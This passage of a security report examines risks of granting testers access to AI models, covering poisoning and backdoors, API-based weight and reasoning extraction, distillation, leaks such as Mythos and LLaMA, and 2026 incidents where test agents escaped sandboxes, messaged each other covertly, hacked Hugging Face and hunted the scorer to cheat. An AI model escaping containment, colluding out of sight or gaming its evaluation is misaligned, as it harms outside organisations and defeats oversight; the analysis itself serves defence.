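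The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. The team judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means visibly damaged writing, and the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 with 250 or more documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. If a saboteur needed to control 0.1% of the training text, they would have to supply 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many.

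A tester's examples would more likely enter during fine-tuning, and the team tested that stage too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. The outcome again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely helped. Without the trigger, the model refused as it should and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data, so it would probably have passed an ordinary evaluation.

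This is still some way from sabotaging a commercial product. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, and they did not check whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. It is also unclear whether behaviour more elaborate than gibberish needs as few examples. A partner's contribution is easier to check than text from the public web, since the host knows who supplied each file and can read it before using it. Still, the gibberish experiment undermines the idea that a contribution is harmless because it is small.

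Test questions carry a different risk, because a leak can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model can solve a share s of a benchmark's tasks unaided, and a random share f of the tasks leaks into its training data with the answers. If the model memorises every leaked answer, its score rises to s + f(1 − s). A model that can solve 40% of the tasks unaided would score 55% after a quarter of them had leaked. This is an upper limit, since training on an answer doesn't guarantee that the model will reproduce it.

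For tests of dangerous abilities, a dishonest host would want to lower the score. It could train the model to fail the questions it has seen, which would reduce the score to as low as s(1 − f), or 30% in the same example. Wrongly concluding that a model is too weak to help with a weapon is arguably worse than overestimating its mathematical ability. The testers could detect either kind of manipulation by comparing scores on leaked and unleaked questions, but only if they have withheld some questions from the host.

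### Ordinary queries

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a few dollars' worth of queries was enough to copy part of a commercial model. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five of its models through the same API that any customer uses. They targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token the model might produce next.

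The attack works because a model's vocabulary is much larger than its width, the number of values it computes internally just before the last layer. Let h be the width and l the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In the largest LLaMA model, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000. The last layer is a matrix W with l rows and h columns, so each answer's list of 32,000 scores is W multiplied by only 8,192 numbers. Once an attacker has gathered 8,192 independent lists, any further list is a combination of those already collected. The number of independent lists therefore reveals the width, and the lists together determine W, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns. OpenAI's API showed only a few scores per query, but it also let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens, and the team used the two features together to reconstruct the rest.

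Finding the width of OpenAI's Ada model (1,024) cost about $1, and recovering its last layer cost $4. For Babbage, which is twice as wide, the costs were $2 and $12. The team also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths the team found were right. The team estimated that recovering the last layers of the two GPT-3.5 versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them, to keep the weights secure.

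This was the first precise theft of parameters from a deployed language model of this kind, but it took only the last layer. In the largest LLaMA, that layer has about 262 million parameters, 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach a second layer and no immediate practical use for the one they could steal. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested defenses such as removing the adjustment feature, adding noise to the scores, or forbidding customers to adjust scores and read log-probabilities in the same query, since doing both makes the attack ten times cheaper.

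These defences protect against customers, but deeper testing may undo them. Grey-box access (AL2) includes log-probabilities and control over word choice, which may amount to the same combination. A host that grants AL2 should probably assume that the tester can learn the model's width, though most hosts could tolerate that.

Distillation takes far more queries and yields something more useful. The recent evidence comes from companies and governments that observed it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to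 that model within 24 hours.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six firms and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Either part of the list is wrong or it refers to later versions of R1 and V3 that the agencies don't identify.

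A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 was smaller and more targeted. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators tried to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning by manipulating ordinary interactions, without breaking any encryption or entering a database. Developers often hide this reasoning from users, partly because others could train on it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, mostly within two days, and says OpenAI cautioned that the attempts did not necessarily succeed. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Also in July, Moonshot denied having built its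 Kimi K3 model by distillation.

Independent researchers had meanwhile shown that the theft was possible. Tom's Hardware describes their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, published in August. In early July they recovered hidden reasoning in plain text from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the companies acknowledged the report, the same attacks no longer worked.

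All these campaigns used access that any paying customer could get, honestly or by lying. Testers often have better access. According to Hurel and colleagues, grey-box access can include the model's raw written reasoning, so a dishonest tester at that level would openly receive what the July operators were trying to extract. Testers have less time and send fewer requests, though a tester who runs 1,000 tasks ten times each sends 10,000 requests, not far below the July total. Anthropic also lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes as the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Someone who wants a developer's outputs may therefore find it worthwhile to pose as a safety researcher.

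The number of exchanges is not a measure of how good the copies were. Anthropic says that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost, but it does not estimate how much weaker the three developers' models would have been without Claude's answers. In the same post, Anthropic argues for export controls on chips, and a high estimate of the damage would help that case. Researchers could measure the effect by training the same model with and without the stolen answers and comparing the two versions.

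One proposed defence against distillation could interfere with honest tests. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Automated evaluations, like distillation, send many similar requests from new accounts, so a tester whom the host had failed to exempt might unknowingly measure a deliberately degraded model.

### Fine-tuning and write access

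Fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Lermen and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Llama 2-Chat 70B, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Hurel and colleagues cite the experiment to support their high rating for write access. Meta had already published Llama 2's weights, so no host could watch or stop the researchers. A host that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the tester's data and refuse to run the job.

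This does not always protect much. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. But a tester who already has a helpful-only model gains little from stripping safeguards, since the host has already removed them. In that case, the danger of write access comes from what the tester might add.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviour of this kind and found that ordinary safety training did not remove it. The models behaved helpfully until a cue appeared in the prompt, such as a particular year, and then turned harmful. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a model can pass standard safety evaluations because the cue looks like harmless context. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues also found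 that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Souly and colleagues note that these backdoors were added after the main phase of training, which is also when a saboteur with write access would add one.

More recent experiments moved from harmful text to harmful actions. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoored AI agents that make an extra tool call in the background when a trigger is present, while the user sees the usual reply. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor took hold. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor no longer depended on its trigger, which would presumably make it easier to notice. *SilentCall* also describes work by Zhang and Pei (2026), whose backdoored agents sent out users' information disguised as routine searches. None of the protective tools they tried stopped the agents. In a joint test, such an agent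 might be running in the same environment as a partner's credentials and secret questions.

Backdoor detection has improved since 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises Microsoft's tests of a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. For backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. For a harder backdoor, which made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

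These results are good, but the samples are small. The scanner missed five poisoned models, about one in eight. It raised no false alarms in 13 tries, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. A host could tolerate that rate because it can investigate alarms. The misses matter more when the saboteur can choose the type of backdoor and test it against a published scanner beforehand.

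Other methods look for something easier to find than the exact trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple probes, which read a model's activations, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that they scored a misbehaving case higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text related to the trigger. In a replication of the sleeper-agent experiment, where the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method found phrases about deployment, though none of them set off the backdoor. On a model whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found role-play in archaic language. In both cases, an investigator would have a strong lead but could not prove anything.

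The researchers who run such tests know that some of the models have backdoors, but a host inspecting a model after a joint test doesn't know whether it has one. If the host kept the original model, it can simply discard every copy that a tester was able to change. It then needs a scanner only if it wants to keep the tester's changes or suspects that the original also has a backdoor.

Testers who suspect the host are worse off, because they can't use methods that read activations if they are limited to prompts and answers. In this case, deeper access makes joint testing safer by giving them a chance of finding a backdoor that the host has overlooked or hidden.

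### Copying the weights

Arithmetic is enough to show how quickly a model's weights can be copied, so no experiment is needed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices have, would transfer it in about two hours and 13 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, it would take a little over 13 minutes. Developers sometimes store weights at four bits each, which would halve both times.

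A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, whereas the attack on the last layer recovers well under 1% of its parameters and distillation produces an imitation of uncertain quality. A tester who had permission only to read the weights can also fine-tune the copy, strip its safeguards as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama, and run it without filters, logs or an expiry date. The distinction between read and write access therefore holds only while the weights stay on the host's machines. This is presumably why Hurel and colleagues gave read access the only HIGH rating for model theft in their matrix.

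Because the file is so large, the host can also defend it by capping outgoing data. A tester who takes home 10,000 transcripts of 50 kilobytes each needs to move half a gigabyte, one two-thousandth of the size of the model. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, that would take an afternoon, but stealing the model would take 1,000 days. A cap is unusually robust because it doesn't depend on recognising malicious behaviour. It is weaker when several testers have separate allowances and pool them, since five of them could remove the model in 200 days. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive.

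This defence is harder to use with white-box testing, because activations take up a lot of space. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, storing each activation in two bytes, produces about 1.6 megabytes of activations per token. A 1,000-token answer therefore produces about 1.6 gigabytes, more than the whole daily allowance. The host can raise the cap, which also makes theft easier, or require testers to analyse the activations on machines the host controls and take away only the results. Hurel and colleagues list such "no-export environments" among their controls against theft.

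### Depth of access and measured harm

The harm from theft does rise with deeper access. Queries revealed the width of a model and one of its layers, and earlier work that Carlini and colleagues cite found that an attacker on the same server could learn the sizes of all the hidden layers. Read access to the weights exposes the whole model. But almost all of the loss comes when the weights can be copied out of the developer's systems. A tester who sees activations through an API, without the weights, poses a theft risk much closer to an ordinary customer's than to that of someone who can copy the weights.

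Sabotage does not follow the same order, because someone who has never queried the model can plant a backdoor with a few hundred documents if the host trains on them. Write access is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on the host using the data or on the backdoor surviving later training. But in the experiments, the number of documents needed did not grow with the size of the model, so a benchmark partner whose data end up in training deserves some of the suspicion that hosts have for people with write access.

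Distillation is the other case where shallow access is riskier than commonly assumed. It is also the only one of these attacks for which companies report millions of attempts outside the lab. That may reflect opportunity more than danger, because anyone can open an API account and very few people can reach a developer's servers. Researchers face the same constraint, so they measured query attacks on commercial products but studied write access mostly on open models with at most 70 billion parameters. No white-box tests of closed commercial models were on public record by January 2026, so the lack of measured harm from such access is not much reassurance.

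## Cases in which people misused or leaked access

In a few recorded cases outside the laboratory, people exceeded the access a developer had given them or let it leak. These cases involve a contractor, outside researchers, a training-data supplier and the sponsor of a benchmark. The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the closest to a failure of evaluation access, though much of the public information about it comes from one anonymous person.

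### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic did not release it generally and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it to find weaknesses in their own software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 further organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says that CAISI and the National Security Agency reportedly had access as well.

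A handful of people in a private Discord channel started using Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of its announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, on 21 April, based on an anonymous source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models, partly by running bots that search public websites for details that developers have carelessly posted.

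The group got in with the help of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Extracts from Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* say that this person had permission to use Anthropic models and software for evaluating them, from a company for which the person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. On this account, the access was given for evaluation work. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that says Bloomberg interviewed the contractor, so the account appears to be the contractor's own.

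Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed less, saying that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" but not what the vendor did. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* says Anthropic's vendors help develop its models, which could include testing or other work. Bloomberg withheld the vendor's name for security reasons. The claim about evaluation work depends on one person's word, though it is plausible because developers commonly hire contractors to test models.

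The permission apparently did not extend to Mythos. The group guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Bloomberg's source said that a recent breach at Mercor had revealed such details. Mercor is a startup that recruits people to help train AI models, and several leading developers use it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a group called Lapsus$ entered Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other hackers had already compromised. The intruders allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, and people whose personal information had leaked sued the startup.

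It is unclear how much the Mercor data helped the Discord group. Someone who used Anthropic's other models at work would probably have seen the format anyway, and The Next Web attributes the guess to familiarity with Anthropic's conventions without mentioning Mercor. The breach may only have saved the group some effort. The contractor's credentials probably mattered more, since knowing a restricted model's address should not normally be enough to use it.

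Anthropic's statements in April gave no sign that it had discovered the group itself. The users tried to avoid notice by giving the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) states that they still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so the unauthorised use lasted at least 14 days.

It remains unclear when the group lost its access and what Anthropic's inquiry found. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says that Anthropic disabled commercial access to Mythos on 12 June, after the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, but that some American partners kept their access. If the group was still using the model by then, the order may not have stopped it.

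No harm is publicly known. Anthropic said in April that it had no evidence of activity beyond the vendor's environment or of any effect on its own systems. The source said the group wanted to play with new models and had not given Mythos any cybersecurity tasks. A live demonstration could prove that the group had access, but not what it had done with the model in the previous two weeks. Anthropic could presumably check this against its logs, if the vendor's environment kept them. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, which would make the incident much more serious. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed or denied this.

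Security specialists disagree about the main lesson. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio Technologies blamed the design of the controls, telling SiliconANGLE that the breach had required only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". Lindner's explanation implies that Anthropic should have admitted fewer people, while Varadarajan's implies that a larger group might have been safe if each account had given access only to the models its owner needed.

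The known facts fit Varadarajan's explanation better. The contractor had permission to test other models and managed to reach this one, and was not a Glasswing user who passed on a password. A shorter list of Glasswing partners would not have kept that person out. It might still have prevented other leaks, so Lindner could be right about restricted releases in general, even if not about this one.

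The group sent the model prompts and received answers, and there is no report that it obtained the weights or saw the model's internals. This is the shallowest kind of access, although the model was restricted and had dangerous abilities. Anthropic could also end the access by moving the model or, if it knew which account to close, by closing that account.

### Meta's LLaMA weights

Meta had no such remedy in 2023, because it had let outside researchers download the weights of LLaMA. It announced this family of language models in February and shared it with researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody shared the files through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. From then on, anyone could obtain the model without asking Meta.

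Discovering the leak required no investigation because the files were publicly available. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about it that June. Drawing on the senators' letter, Hurel and colleagues say that Meta had distributed the model without restricting access to it or to the underlying data and software. They classify the case as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection.

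That fairly describes Meta's part in it, but somebody also chose to upload the files. The case could equally count as model theft under the taskforce's own definitions. The category affects which remedy looks best. Better settings might prevent an accident, but once a researcher has a complete copy, settings on Meta's servers cannot stop that person from sharing it.

The harm from the leak is difficult to measure. Enthusiasts were soon running LLaMA on their own computers, and some presumably used it for things Meta would not have allowed. But in July 2023 Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, which gave anyone looking for a model they could run without supervision a better one. Researchers would need to know who used which model to separate the leak's harm from the effects of models Meta released on purpose, and nobody collects that data for downloaded weights.

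LLaMA is nevertheless the clearest recorded example of deeper access causing a loss that the host could not reverse. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A similar leak from a leading developer today would be worse, because the models are far more capable and the developer might have no plans to publish a successor. Meta had given the weights to researchers to study, not to partners in a supervised test, so the case is stronger evidence about the risks of handing over copies than about the risks of white-box testing on a host's own machines.

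### An unprotected folder

A much smaller leak came to light in July 2025, when Business Insider reported that the contractor Surge AI had left a folder of Anthropic-related material open to anyone online. The folder contained guidance for Surge AI's gig workers on which websites to use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues note that Business Insider found no evidence of malicious use, and they mention no model, credentials or test results among the contents.

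A competitor could have used the list to learn something about Anthropic's choice of sources, and a critic could perhaps have used it in an argument about copyright. Either would have done little damage compared with a leaked model. The lack of evidence of misuse is weak reassurance, because someone who reads an open file and says nothing may leave no trace that the owner would think to look for.

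The taskforce uses the case to illustrate access persistence, but it fits accidental exposure better. Nobody had kept an old account, and the folder needed no password, so an expiry date on the workers' passwords would not have protected it. This suggests some caution about the taskforce's ratings, since experts who classify the same incident differently may rate the same danger in different columns.

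Surge's work was for training, not evaluation, so the case is only an analogy for joint testing. It is a close one, because testers also keep notes and tasks in shared folders, and anyone can leave a folder open by accident. Settings in outside environments can also fail without anyone exploiting them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says a misconfigured third-party evaluation environment led to incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems without human instruction.

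### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Bucknall and colleagues thought that writing benchmarks together carried only limited risk. The dispute over FrontierMath is a useful test of that view because it involved no access to anyone's model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, introduced the benchmark in November 2024. Mathematicians had written hundreds of new problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve, and Epoch did not publish them.

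OpenAI had paid for much of this work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In January 2025, a contractor's post on the forum LessWrong drew wide attention to the arrangement. Some of the mathematicians said they had not known that OpenAI would have this access and might not have contributed if they had.

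Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the institute had made a mistake in not being more transparent. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of them, and that it would withhold the solutions to about 50 from OpenAI as a check.

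OpenAI denied using the benchmark to improve its score. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, wrote on X that the company had not trained on FrontierMath problems or on data derived from them. He said OpenAI downloaded the benchmark long after it had fixed o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

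The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that the earlier score was inflated. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power and better supporting software, and that the two tests covered different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December.

The withheld solutions allow a more direct check, which is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on those whose solutions OpenAI lacks, but 50 problems is a small sample. If a model solves 25% of them, the margin of error at the 95% confidence level is about 12 percentage points either way. The comparison would therefore clearly show wholesale memorisation, but a modest advantage could easily be mistaken for chance.

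There is no public proof that OpenAI misused the problems, and the known damage was to confidence in a score. This is compatible with the judgement that benchmark work carries limited risk. But a benchmark exists to produce scores that people can trust, and OpenAI's access alone was enough to cast doubt on one. OpenAI may also have gained an advantage without breaking its promise, because a developer that holds hard problems and their solutions can check its progress privately at any time, while competitors must wait for somebody else to test their models.

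The weakness at Epoch was a conflict of interest, a more ordinary problem than the sabotage and spying by rivals that concerned Bucknall and colleagues. A company with a stake in the result had paid for the test, owned most of it and had kept its role confidential. Outsiders had only a verbal agreement and the company's word to assure them that it had not used the answers.

### States and rival developers

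None of these cases, and none of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues collected, is a confirmed instance of a state or a rival developer exploiting a joint test. The closest incidents in their collection are the case of a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with economic espionage in 2025, and the suspicion that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. Neither had access as a tester, since the former employee was an insider and DeepSeek allegedly abused an API open to customers.

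Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get into Mythos, China already had. He offered no evidence. His reasoning has some force, because a foreign intelligence service has more skill and money than a group of hobbyists and would gain more from the model. But it suggests only that a state could probably have got in, not that one tried or that it chose this route over buying access through a front company.

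### More organisations with access

Lindner also argues that a leak becomes more likely as more parties receive access. The earlier example of five organisations used an invented 2% yearly risk for each. At that rate, if breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of n organisations is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% for ten organisations and 45% for 30. Project Glasswing started with around 50 organisations, and IBTimes UK, citing CyberScoop, says it had grown to roughly 200 in 15 countries by late May. For those sizes, the formula gives 64% and 98%.

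Compromises at different organisations are probably not independent, because organisations use the same cloud services, contractors and open-source tools. Mercor served several developers, and intruders got into its systems through a flaw in a tool that many companies use. If a shared vendor has a 1% chance of failing each year and exposes every organisation when it does, and each organisation also has its own risk of 1.01%, each organisation's total risk remains 2%. The chance that at least one of n organisations is compromised in a year is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.9899ⁿ.

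| Organisations with access | Independent risks | About half of each risk from one shared vendor | All risk from one shared vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 30 | 45% | 27% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 2% |

Sharing a vendor thus makes it less likely that at least one organisation is compromised, provided that each organisation's total risk stays at 2%. In every column, an average of 0.6 of the 30 organisations would be compromised each year, but when all the risk comes from one vendor, all 30 would be compromised at once in an average of one year in 50, and none in the other 49. Such a simultaneous failure is hardly worse than a single one if the organisations all hold the same secret, but 30 times as bad if each holds a different one.

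In practice, a shared vendor may raise each organisation's risk above 2%, because it can add its own weaknesses to those the organisations already have, and a vendor with 30 important clients attracts more skilled thieves than one with a single client. If the 1% comes on top of an independent 2%, the chance for 30 organisations is 46%, slightly above the original figure.

One breach can also make the next one easier. If Bloomberg's source is right, data stolen from Mercor helped people find a model that they reached through a different vendor. The formula does not account for this, because it treats each organisation's risk as independent of the others.

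The risk also varies over the year. The Discord group got into Mythos on the first day, when curiosity was greatest and outsiders knew there was something new to find. An organisation with 5,000 users is presumably a bigger risk than one with five. To estimate the risk realistically, a host would need to know how many people had access, which systems they shared and what each account could reach. The number of organisations is a poor substitute for this information, but it is often the only figure the public gets.

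### Unreported cases

The recorded cases cannot show how often people misuse or leak access, because nobody knows how many cases went unrecorded. According to Hurel and colleagues, public disclosure of incidents remains limited, and no comprehensive system exists for reporting misuse of models. A vendor that finds an intruder may fear losing its contract if it tells the developer, and a developer may prefer to close the account quietly.

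The cases on record also came to light in ways that a careful thief would avoid. The Mythos user talked to a journalist, and whoever leaked LLaMA put it on a public network. The contractor's folder was open to anyone who found it, and OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became known when Epoch disclosed it. A spy who quietly copied a model would have left reporters nothing to find. Public records therefore probably overrepresent hobbyists, careless contractors and people who want attention, and the kinds of theft that policy analysts fear most are among the least likely to appear in them.

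The absence of reports does not justify assuming that there are many hidden thefts, since there would also be no reports if no thefts had occurred. If the reporting is accurate, the cases do show that someone with permission to evaluate a developer's models can apparently reach a model outside that permission, and that weights given to approved researchers can become public within days. One example is enough to prove each point.

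Estimating a rate would also require the number of tests without incident. Hurel and colleagues say the British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Adding CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations gives about 70 tests, ignoring any overlap. Even if none had led to a leak, and the hosts could be sure of it, the true rate could be as high as about 4% per test at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a developer that arranged 20 tests a year would have a better than even chance of at least one leak.

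## Cases in which the tested model broke out of the test environment

AI agents, which are models that use a computer to work through a task on their own, carried out the clearest break-ins connected with AI testing in 2026, with no dishonest tester involved. They attacked outside organisations while developers and testers were measuring the agents' hacking skills. Hurel and colleagues had mentioned this danger but left it out of their ratings. OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw. In tests that used environments from Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, the supposedly closed environment had an open internet connection.

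### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally stop such work, to measure the most the models could do. The models had no direct internet connection and could install software only from a package server on OpenAI's network.

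According to OpenAI, agents began using an unknown flaw in that server on 8 July to reach the internet. They collected passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents also got into four accounts at other services.

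OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to leave each other messages on the package server, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent took part. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's records contain 17,613 separate actions.

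Hugging Face detected the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools, and cut off access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, stated that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

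OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until 20 July. An alert on 19 July had been about agents attacking OpenAI's own research servers. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.

There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they saw no need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access the next day.

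OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI reached that conclusion in hindsight, and staff had already received alerts in June and July without realizing how serious they were.

### What the agents were after

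OpenAI said in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer and reject anything that looked like cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the answers alone would have earned a pass.

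Both explanations concern cheating at the test, and neither group found any other aim. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This suggests that the design of a test affects how dangerous it is to run. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of these are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

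Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including over 1,000 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but they spent only six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered whether their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions despite these limitations.

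The test relied on work from several organisations, as joint tests do, although it was not strictly a joint test because no outside tester took part. Outside researchers had written the benchmark, the software company JFrog had made the package server's software, and Hugging Face stored related test data. The agents copied private files from a second benchmark, CyberGym, and uploaded some of them, encrypted, to a public page. They also replaced a component of CyberGym on OpenAI's package server with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test ran the altered component. An attacker might well have chosen the same place to plant the kind of backdoor in shared infrastructure that Bucknall and colleagues warned about.

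### Irregular's open environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. All six involved an environment supplied by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until late July, although the earliest cases dated from April.

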